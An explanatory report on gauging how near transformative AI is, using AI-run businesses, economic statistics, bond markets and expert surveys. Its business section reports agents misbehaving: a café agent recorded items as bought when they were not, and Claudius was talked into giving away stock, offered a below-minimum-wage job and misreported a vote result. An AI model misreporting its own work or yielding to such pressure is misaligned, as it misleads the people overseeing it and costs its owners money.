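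Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable despite its CEO, Cash. It gave more of the credit to better tools and to a rule that Claudius must look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses. Cotra's measure of code that AI both writes and reviews calls for caution for the same reason, since a second copy of a model may miss the first copy's mistakes.

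People also had to intervene several times. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the AI boss's name, Claudius confused the name with the job and announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, so the people running the project had to take back control.

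The customers also helped, because Anthropic's staff had tired of pressing for discounts. But reporters in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, who were new to the agent, talked it into giving away products and buying a PlayStation and a live fish, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

### Andon Market and the cafés

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop managed by Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* also lists supplier contracts among Luna's decisions. The shop sells books,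 candles, prints and games.

People at Andon Labs still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise. The company also formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

In August, news media reported that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan gives a less dramatic account, in which Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The scale above counts prompts as well as reversed decisions because of cases like this, in which nobody overruled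 Luna but people had to prompt it to make a decision.

An official log could also miss what happens on the shop floor. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk's interview with *IEEE Spectrum*. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he said, with an AI that has a checklist. He called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off. But he sometimes ignored its requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended.

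The shop has not met its one goal. Thirteen days after it opened, Luna's post *On Running a Real Business* reported growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club. Luna also expected to turn a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. An SFGATE reporter quoted by Slashdot found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. By mid-September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. At $8,000 a month, the remaining money would run out around the end of April 2027, about a third of the way through the lease. It may last longer, because some of the early spending went on setting up the shop.

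Andon Labs also runs cafés. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. When one café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. A café in Sweden passed a government labour inspection, which is evidence that it met its duties as an employer, but not that it makes money or rarely needs help.

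Petersson told Fortune that agents do better in simpler businesses, and that he doubted people could run a vending machine much better than AI. A trial with about 25 Fortune staff gave mixed support. The agent refused a request backed by a forged letter, which might well have fooled Claudius. But it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in at once, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

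### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In the latest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent businesses and run them with real money and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the first results, which Andon Labs published on 5 December. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses. Every business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email. The agents could not contact strangers to win customers.

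All 15 businesses lost money. One, called Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177, while another, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first of the three models, with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three, so a high rank reflects caution more than business skill.

The trial shows that agents can open a business and start trading without help. It is much weaker evidence that they can't run one at a profit, because many businesses started by people would also lose money in their first three days. Leaving the same agents in charge for a year would be a far better test of profitability.

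### How the cases score

| Case | Decisions | Money | Time | Human corrections | Results | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first month | 1 | 0 | 0 | Not published | 0 | 0 |
| Project Vend, second phase | 0 | 0 | 1 | Not published | At most 1 | 0 |
| Andon Market | 1 | At most 1 | 1 | Not published | 0 | 0 |
| Andon Labs' cafés | At most 2 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
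| Make Me a Million-Bench | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The table omits Vending-Bench because it is a simulation, with no owner's money at risk. It also omits Tang Yu, Mika and Diella because their announcements included no spending limits or correction rates to score.

None of the scored cases reaches level 1, but they fall short for different reasons. The vending business made money for months, but people checked every purchase. It could reach level 1 if Anthropic let the agent buy $10,000 of stock a year unchecked, people rarely had to correct it, and the business still covered its costs, including the cost of running Claude. Andon Market has more authority but much worse results. The 15 online businesses had the most freedom, but for only three days and with very little money.

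Andon Labs could publish a monthly count of how often its staff approved, corrected or prompted Luna, since it presumably has the messages. Without that count, outsiders have to choose between Petersson's description of businesses with no human decision-makers and the SFGATE reporter's view that people rubber-stamp whatever Luna decides.

### Delay and publicity

Law and custom could keep AI out of executive roles long after it is able to do the work. Measuring authority instead of titles avoids the problem of rules on who can be a director, but the people liable for an AI's mistakes may still be reluctant to give it authority. Banks, insurers and large customers may also insist on dealing with a human. The absence of AI executives is therefore weak evidence that AI couldn't do the job.

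To avoid some of this delay, Petersson suggests that a large company could have AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. The AI would decide the same questions as the managers, but nobody would carry out its decisions. This needs no change in the law and could reveal gross errors early, but it can't fully measure results. For example, if the AI would have cut a price that the managers kept, the company can't know how many more customers the cut would have attracted.

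Publicity gives firms a reason to hand control to an AI system before they trust it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the start-up behind it. The shop has attracted press coverage. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) said that Luna, the shop's AI agent, effectively acts as chief executive, and Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* called it the CEO. Andon Labs has since opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform on which it runs its businesses. If the coverage brings in customers for Pion, losing $40,000 on the shop could be cheap advertising. The company may also be sincere in calling the shop safety research, but that too would be a reason to run it at a loss.

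The best protection against this problem is the money at stake, because publicity might be worth a few hundred thousand dollars to a start-up, but hardly any firm would risk $100 million a year for it. The publicity objection is therefore strong against every case so far, but would be weak against a real level 3. The objection about delay becomes stronger as the sums grow, because large companies have more regulators, shareholders and lawyers to satisfy. As a result, AI executives are likely to look closer than they are when judged by small trials, and further away when judged by large companies.

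Petersson guessed in June 2026 that AI was about two years from being able to run a company like Walmart, and five years from running health care. Even if he is right and Walmart hands over control to AI as soon as it can, the three years that level 3 requires would not end until 2031. Observers who want an earlier signal could track how much firms let their agents spend without approval. A retailer that raised this limit from $500 to $50,000 in a year, without announcing it, would be showing that it trusted its agents.

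## Economic statistics and market prices

If AI took over enough work to be transformative, output, wages and profits would eventually change. Economic statistics are therefore the indicators closest to the definition of transformative AI, and under the growth-based definition they determine whether AI is transformative. These statistics change late, but market prices could move much earlier because investors act on what they expect.

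### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for early signs of a point after which information technology makes growth rise faster and faster. The model behind the tests has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers, software and the like). Its basic equation is

growth of output = α(k + a) + (1 − α)n

where k is the growth in the amount of capital, a is the yearly improvement in that capital, n is the growth of labour, and α is capital's share of income. Suppose capital grows by 3% a year and improves by 10%, while labour stays constant. If α is 40%, output grows by 5.2% a year. If α is 80%, it grows by 10.4%, and the extra output can pay for more capital, which raises growth again.

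Whether capital's share of income (α) rises depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily firms replace people with machines when machines get cheaper. If it is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on machines. If it is below 1, that share shrinks and scarce labour eventually limits growth. In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25, kept labour constant and let capital improve by 10% a year. Growth rose sharply after about 70 years, passing 20% a year at roughly the point where capital's share passed 80%. Wages also rose faster and faster, even though workers' share of income shrank towards zero, so a falling labour share doesn't by itself mean workers are getting poorer.

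The table lists six tests of the model. Nordhaus's results come from a draft of the article that used American data up to about 2015. The last column gives the 1 July 2026 ratings from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which reruns three of the tests and adds other indicators.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Ambiguous, since estimates are close to 1 | Not tracked, because it is hard to measure |
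| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but 80% is not due until about 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not tracked, because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive, but more than 100 years away | Mild for computing equipment, strong for software and research |
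| Official statistics are hiding rapid productivity growth | Negative | Not tracked yet |

Falling prices of capital goods matter for the fourth test. If firms spend a constant share of their income on computers while the price of computing halves, the real amount of computing per unit of output doubles. Nordhaus found a modest rise of this kind for information capital, which was too small a part of total capital to stop the overall ratio of capital to output from drifting down. Nordhaus also found that consumers had shifted their spending slightly away from the goods whose prices fell fastest, which lowered overall growth by about 0.1% a year.

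The projected date of 2100 assumes that capital's share keeps rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. Workers in the US nonfarm business sector received 52.7% of its output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The remaining 47.3% would take another 70 years to reach 80% at that pace, so the record low has hardly changed the projected date. However, a linear projection is a poor way to forecast a process that is expected to accelerate.

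The Stanford lab rates each indicator by comparing the past year's data with the range expected if the series had stopped trending in 2010. A value at or above the 80th percentile of that range counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th as strong. Of the twelve indicators, six were neutral, four mild and two strong, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, two or three of the twelve would reach at least "mild" by chance. Six did, but three of those six measure computers and software in slightly different ways. The method also counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Capital's share, for example, was rising long before language models existed.

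One of the lab's additions is close to Cotra's idea of a self-sufficient AI population. The lab calculates how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making machines with no paid human labour. For electronics, the share is flat or slightly falling.

### Christiano's doubling test

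In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed judging how suddenly transformative AI arrives by whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year.

Suppose output grows by 6%, 12%, 24% and 48% in four successive years, then doubles in the fifth. Output would have more than doubled in the first four years, so the change would count as gradual. If growth in those four years were instead 3%, 5%, 10% and 30%, output would have risen by only 55% before the fifth year, and the change would count as sudden.

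Two observers with the same data would agree on the result, but only once growth was already extraordinary. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, or 13% over four years. Christiano's reason for expecting the gradual path can be checked sooner. He argues that before there is an extremely capable AI system, there will probably be a slightly worse one, which firms will use as soon as it is profitable. If so, productivity should pick up well before output doubles.

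### Output and productivity in 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by about 1.1% in the three months. The first estimate, published four weeks earlier, was 3.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). In two quarters of 2025, the annual rate was as low as 0.1% and 0.2% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Because estimates are revised and growth varies this much between quarters, one strong quarter is a very weak indicator of transformative AI.

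Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a more useful indicator than total output because it leaves out growth that comes from people working more hours. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. A month earlier, the bureau had estimated 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth over a full year is a steadier measure, and the bureau raised that estimate only from 2.1% to 2.4%.

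| Period | Growth in US productivity per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to autumn 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to autumn 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade to roughly its long-run average, but it varies widely across the economy. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3% a year since late 2019, while productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0% in the latest year. Several years of 5% growth across the whole economy would be a clear break with the past.

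Economists already disagreed about productivity growth in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, put it at 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade. Brynjolfsson thought the economy was entering a "harvest phase" in which earlier investment in AI pays off, though he wanted several more periods of growth to confirm it. *The Economist* put 2025 growth at 1.9% in *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article carried by The Nightly. The latest figure, 2.4%, is about halfway between the two.

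Productivity can also rise for reasons unrelated to better technology. From 1995 to 2000, American output grew by about 5% a year, well above its norm, and productivity rose with it. After the crisis of 2009, productivity rose mainly because firms cut hours faster than output fell. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that recent growth looks like 2009. In the latest year, output rose 2.6% and hours rose 0.2%, which doesn't closely match either period. But AI that did the work of new recruits would also produce this pattern, so the data can't rule out an effect from AI.

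Some of the growth comes from building AI rather than using it. In the third quarter, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%. The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related capital accounted for about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Such estimates need to allow for imports. If a firm buys $1 billion of foreign chips, investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so the purchase adds nothing to American output. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that a surge in chip imports weighed on growth in the third quarter. Building a data centre adds to output even if the data centre is never used.

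### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated in 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict (31.9 million instead of 33.4 million). Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The fall came mostly from firms that stopped hiring rather than from layoffs.

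The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier found a gap twice as large. He projected forward the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in finance, information and professional services grew by a steady 1.9% a year. He thought that even a generous allowance for error would leave 2 million missing jobs, still more than the later report found with a longer baseline.

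The researchers behind the figure of 1.5 million caution that AI may not explain all of it. Higher interest rates discourage hiring, and many firms had hired far too many people during the pandemic. The timing supports their caution. Employment in the main white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). That was the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, too early for firms to have reorganised around it. AI could still be why hiring hasn't recovered. These sectors kept increasing their output with fewer people, as one would expect if software were doing more of the work.

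Comparisons between groups are better evidence of AI's effect on jobs than a national trend, because interest rates affect everyone. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, it was harming workers aged 22 to 25 the most. The industry comparison is imperfect because the industries that adopted AI first, such as software, also overhired during the pandemic.

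Even if AI had caused the whole gap, 1.5 million jobs is less than 5% of white-collar employment. Karnofsky's detailed definition requires AI that could do the work of most full-time jobs.

### What national accounts leave out

AI might be adding more to the economy than the statistics record. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect official figures to reveal a transformation only after long delays, for several reasons:

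- **Free services.** In May 2025, ChatGPT had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard plan and an estimated 400 million weekly users. National accounts record what the subscribers pay, but not the benefit to everyone else.
- **Quality.** If a subscription costs the same as last year but the model does twice as much, real output has risen. Statisticians will miss this unless they treat the improvement as a fall in price, which is hard when the product keeps changing.
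- **AI inside other products.** Firms often get AI as part of a search engine or an office program, so surveys record it as ordinary software or not at all.
- **Cheap creations.** Accountants usually value a company's own software or advertising films at what they cost to make. If AI makes a film for almost nothing, the accounts record almost no investment, however useful the film is.

When statisticians count investment late, measured productivity growth can be too low at first and too high later. Suppose a firm of 100 people has 20 of them spend a year redesigning the business around AI instead of doing their normal work. Its measured output falls from 100 to 80, because statisticians don't count the redesign as a product. If output then rises to 110 with the same staff, measured productivity jumps by 37.5% in one year, although the true gain over the original level is 10%. Economists call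 this pattern a J-curve. Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase" is the upward part of the curve, so a rapid rise in that phase may partly reflect earlier work that wasn't counted at the time.

These gaps could hide a modest gain, but not explosive growth. If output were growing by 20% a year and the accounts showed 3%, they would miss output worth about a sixth of the economy in the first year. Nordhaus also looked for unexplained productivity gains in the industries that use computers and software, which should appear if those technologies were improving much faster than the statistics recorded. He found none in the data up to 2014.

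Physical quantities avoid some of these problems. Coyle and Poquiz suggest watching electricity, since forecasters expect the power demand of American data centres to grow by 7% to 18% a year until 2030. Stanford rates electricity generation as mild evidence. Electricity use reflects how much AI is running, but it is a poor measure of the value of the work.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a way to infer investors' expectations from the bond market. They argue that if people expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high, whether they expected it to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, and people who expect to be dead have little reason to save either. In both cases fewer people lend, so borrowers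 have to pay higher rates.

In a standard simplified form, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + θg + δ

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, δ is the chance each year of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and θ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, g at 1.5% and no risk of catastrophe, r is 2.5%. If people expect growth of 10%, r rises to 11%. If they expect ordinary growth but a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, it is 7.5%.

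When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the market was badly wrong.

The Stanford lab tracks the yield on ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds. It rated the yield as neutral in June 2026, but by July had moved it to mild evidence of transformative AI, calling rates elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. Heavy government borrowing can also raise rates. So can borrowing to build data centres, which requires lenders and builders to expect decent profits but not transformative AI.

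It is also hard to infer a probability from the rate. If investors were certain that growth would rise to 10% halfway through the life of a 30-year bond, the numbers above would give a rate of about 6.75%. If they thought this had a 20% chance of happening, the rate would be only about 3.0%, half a point above normal. Investors value money most if growth doesn't rise, because they would then be relatively poor, so that outcome dominates the bond's price. A low rate therefore shows that investors aren't confident of transformative AI, but they could still think it has a one-in-five chance.

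Economists also dispute whether interest rates would rise at all. One objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar will be worth less to people once they are richer, so they have less reason to save now. But if growth brings new goods, such as a treatment that slows ageing, people may want to save for them, which would hold rates down.

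Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has published models with opposite predictions for interest rates. In Maresca (2025), interest rates rise well before transformative AI arrives because households compete for wealth, which will matter more afterwards. A later paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between households. In that model, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares climbs from 6% to more than 20%. The safe rate can fall because average growth doesn't make everyone richer, and workers who expect AI to replace them have a reason to save more and to choose safe assets.

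The argument that expecting a catastrophe would raise real interest rates is probably weaker than the argument that expecting faster growth would. Few people seem to plan their savings around human extinction, and someone who does may still save in case humanity survives. A sharp rise in real rates would be worth investigating, but normal rates are poor evidence that transformative AI is far away.

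### Revenue and capital spending

AI companies' revenue can be measured years before any effect on national growth, and it is harder to fake than a test score because customers have to pay. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Combined revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026.

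This apparent acceleration could come entirely from a change in the mix of companies. Suppose one company has sales of $90 million that triple every year, and another has sales of $10 million that grow tenfold. Their combined sales grow 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. Todd suspected a similar effect, since OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue tripled, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted this could last, because there wasn't enough computing power to serve so many customers.

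AI revenue is still tiny next to the world economy. Cotra's median forecast is that it will reach $110 billion a year in December 2026, about 0.1% of world output. If revenue then quadrupled in a year, the increase would be less than 0.3% of world output, too little to notice in the growth statistics. After four such years, though, revenue would be about $28 trillion a year, nearly a quarter of today's world output. Revenue can therefore show that AI is heading toward very large effects while economic growth still looks normal, provided the trend continues.

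Revenue can also understate the work that AI does. Todd describes a coding task that would cost $30 for a person to do and costs about 30 cents with AI. If the customer would otherwise have hired someone, AI has replaced $30 of work, but the AI company earns only about 30 cents in revenue.

A fixed earnings threshold is easy to check but is a weak measure of AI's effect on society. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report from a European think tank, mentions that Microsoft has used $100 billion in profit as one threshold. Apple has earned about that much in a year, mostly from phones, so a company can reach that level without transformative AI.

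The price of computing power may be a better early signal. If AI systems could do most office work, firms would bid for chips until an hour of computing cost about as much as the work it produced. Todd puts the cost of renting an Nvidia H100 chip at around $2 an hour and a typical American white-collar wage at about $50. Rental prices fell by around 30% a year as chips improved, then rose 30% in four months in early 2026. A shortage of chips or power could cause the same rise without any change in what AI can do.

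Capital spending is an indicator of what the buyers of AI chips expect. The five biggest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, invested $155 billion in 2022 and $380 billion in 2025, and forecasters expect them to invest roughly twice the 2025 amount in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026) point out in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The spending is good evidence that their managers expect very large profits, but much weaker evidence that they are right. A firm may also overspend because it fears falling behind its rivals.

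### Whether normal growth is reassuring

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in 2020 against using economic output to measure how near transformative AI is. He considered the most important point to be the point of no return, after which people can do little to change the outcome. This could come before economic growth changes. For example, a company might automate its own research and keep the resulting systems in-house for a year. Its sales would hardly change and national output would grow as usual, but by then the company might have a lead that no rival or government could close.

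Nordhaus's tests have the same limitation because they extend trends in capital and productivity. An AI system that speeds up AI research inside one firm would barely affect either trend until its products reached customers.

The main reply to Kokotajlo is Christiano's argument about slightly worse systems. If firms profit from each new level of ability as soon as it exists, economic growth should rise as AI improves. So far, the evidence from 2026 favours Kokotajlo. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had become about twice as fast within a year, while American productivity grew at its long-run average.

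The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different conclusion from ordinary growth figures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that new methods affect the economy only after people turn them into products and organisations learn to use them. Learning to use them depends on training, law, liability and habit, and may take decades, as it did with electricity. In their view, slow adoption is evidence about AI itself, because an ability that hospitals or banks can't rely on isn't yet worth much. AI matched experts on GDPval while the economic effects of AI stayed muted, which fits this account well.

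Normal growth in 2026 was likely whether or not transformative AI is near, so it is only weak evidence against transformative AI being near. Suppose someone puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 30%, and thinks normal growth in 2026 had a 90% chance if transformative AI is that close and a 98% chance if it isn't. Seeing normal growth should lower her estimate only to about 28%. Normal growth in 2031 would be much stronger evidence, especially if AI had outperformed people on realistic work for years by then.

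Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for medicine, construction and government, where mistakes have serious consequences and rules are strict, and weaker for AI research. AI companies need no outside permission to use their own systems and have strong reasons to adopt them quickly. At OpenAI, the value of agent use per researcher quadrupled in about two months. If AI research is the route to transformative AI, slow adoption in hospitals would delay the benefits to patients but do little to delay the research.

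Statistics offices could measure the spread of AI far better than they do. Coyle and Poquiz compare British surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI. The surveys asked whether a firm used AI, but not how much it spent or which services it bought.

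## Expert surveys and forecasting questions

Test scores, company records and growth rates each cover one part of the path to transformative AI. There is no agreed formula for combining them, so forecasters use judgement. A forecaster who knows that agents can finish week-long programming tasks, that productivity is growing at its usual rate and that chips are scarce can combine these facts into a single date or probability. Anyone can check how accurate the forecast was when the date comes.

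The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, including Cotra, who estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during 2025. Their median was 65% for autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the medians score 0.12, 0.16 and 0.49. The average of 0.26 is slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill. A fourth forecast, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April.

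### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly questioned a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports 339 experts. The institute also questions about 60 superforecasters, who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. LEAP uses "expert" broadly. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 were computer scientists and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

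The wave most relevant to transformative AI ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panellists placed AI on statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Levels 9 and 10 roughly match Karnofsky's meaning of transformative. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 31.5%.

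The panel also forecast whether and when AGI would arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected this in 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047. The 2050 date is a midpoint that assumes AGI arrives before 2100, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

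By the same calculation, experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20%, well below the 35% chance they gave to an effect at level 9 or 10 by 2040. The two figures needn't match, because they come from different kinds of average. An expert could also consistently hold both views, since AI can be transformative without being able to do every job.

When a panel's judgement decides the outcome, people may be forecasting the panel's votes rather than AI progress itself. In an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. It first reported the experts' average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, and expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 20% even though she thinks rapid progress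 has no chance. Critics pointed this out in November 2025. According to comments on the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, it then revised both the post and its report.

### The panel's definition of AGI, clause by clause

The panel's definition of AGI is exact enough to compare with evidence from 2026.

| Clause | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The system is "commercially available" | Met by the leading models |
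| It outperforms "the 90th percentile professional human employee", by 2025 standards | Not established; GDPval compares AI with experienced practitioners, but not with the top tenth of each occupation |
| It does so in "every primarily non-physical occupation" | Not established; GDPval covers only 44 occupations |
| It does so on "at least 90%" of their useful non-physical tasks | Not met; none of the six systems that Epoch AI tried on its own office work reached the standard of an employee |
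| It costs "no more than 5x" as much as human labour | Met for many tasks that AI can do, such as Todd's 30-cent coding job |
| More than half of the panel agrees that it exists | Not met in spring 2026, judging by the forecast of 2050 |

The third clause is so strict that a system that outperformed nearly everyone in law, finance, software and medicine would still fail it by doing badly in one small office occupation. The cost clause is lenient. If a worker costs $50 an hour, the AI may cost up to $250 for the same work, and few employers would switch at that price. A system could therefore meet the panel's full definition without transforming the economy. A system that failed the third clause could still transform society by automating research.

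Some forecasts cannot be checked because they do not define what they predict. The last of the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, is "AGI 2027". The Korean blogger Jason Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that it is the only one of the nine that nobody can score properly. Benaich normally scores his predictions, and he judged two of the previous year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

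### Every task or every job

The wording of a question can change forecasts more than news about AI does. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116.

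Sarma and colleagues say that the second milestone requires economic deployment as well as ability. But AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and its later analysis treats both questions as questions about feasibility. An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. The 2016 survey had a similar gap, with medians of 45 and 120 years, so the inconsistency isn't limited to one sample.

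Forecasts also depend on how respondents are asked to state their uncertainty. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Comparing two surveys with different framings could therefore show a change of about that size even if opinions had stayed the same. AI Impacts used both framings in each survey, which makes the shift more credible.

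To combine the answers, AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three numbers, then averaged the curves. The resulting median date can depend heavily on a few respondents. Suppose half the respondents are sure the machines will arrive by 2035, and the other half are sure they won't arrive before 2100. The average curve stays at 50% for 65 years, and one more respondent on either side could move the median by decades. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends giving two points on the curve instead of one date. Its combined forecast, which uses the questions about both tasks and occupations, gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

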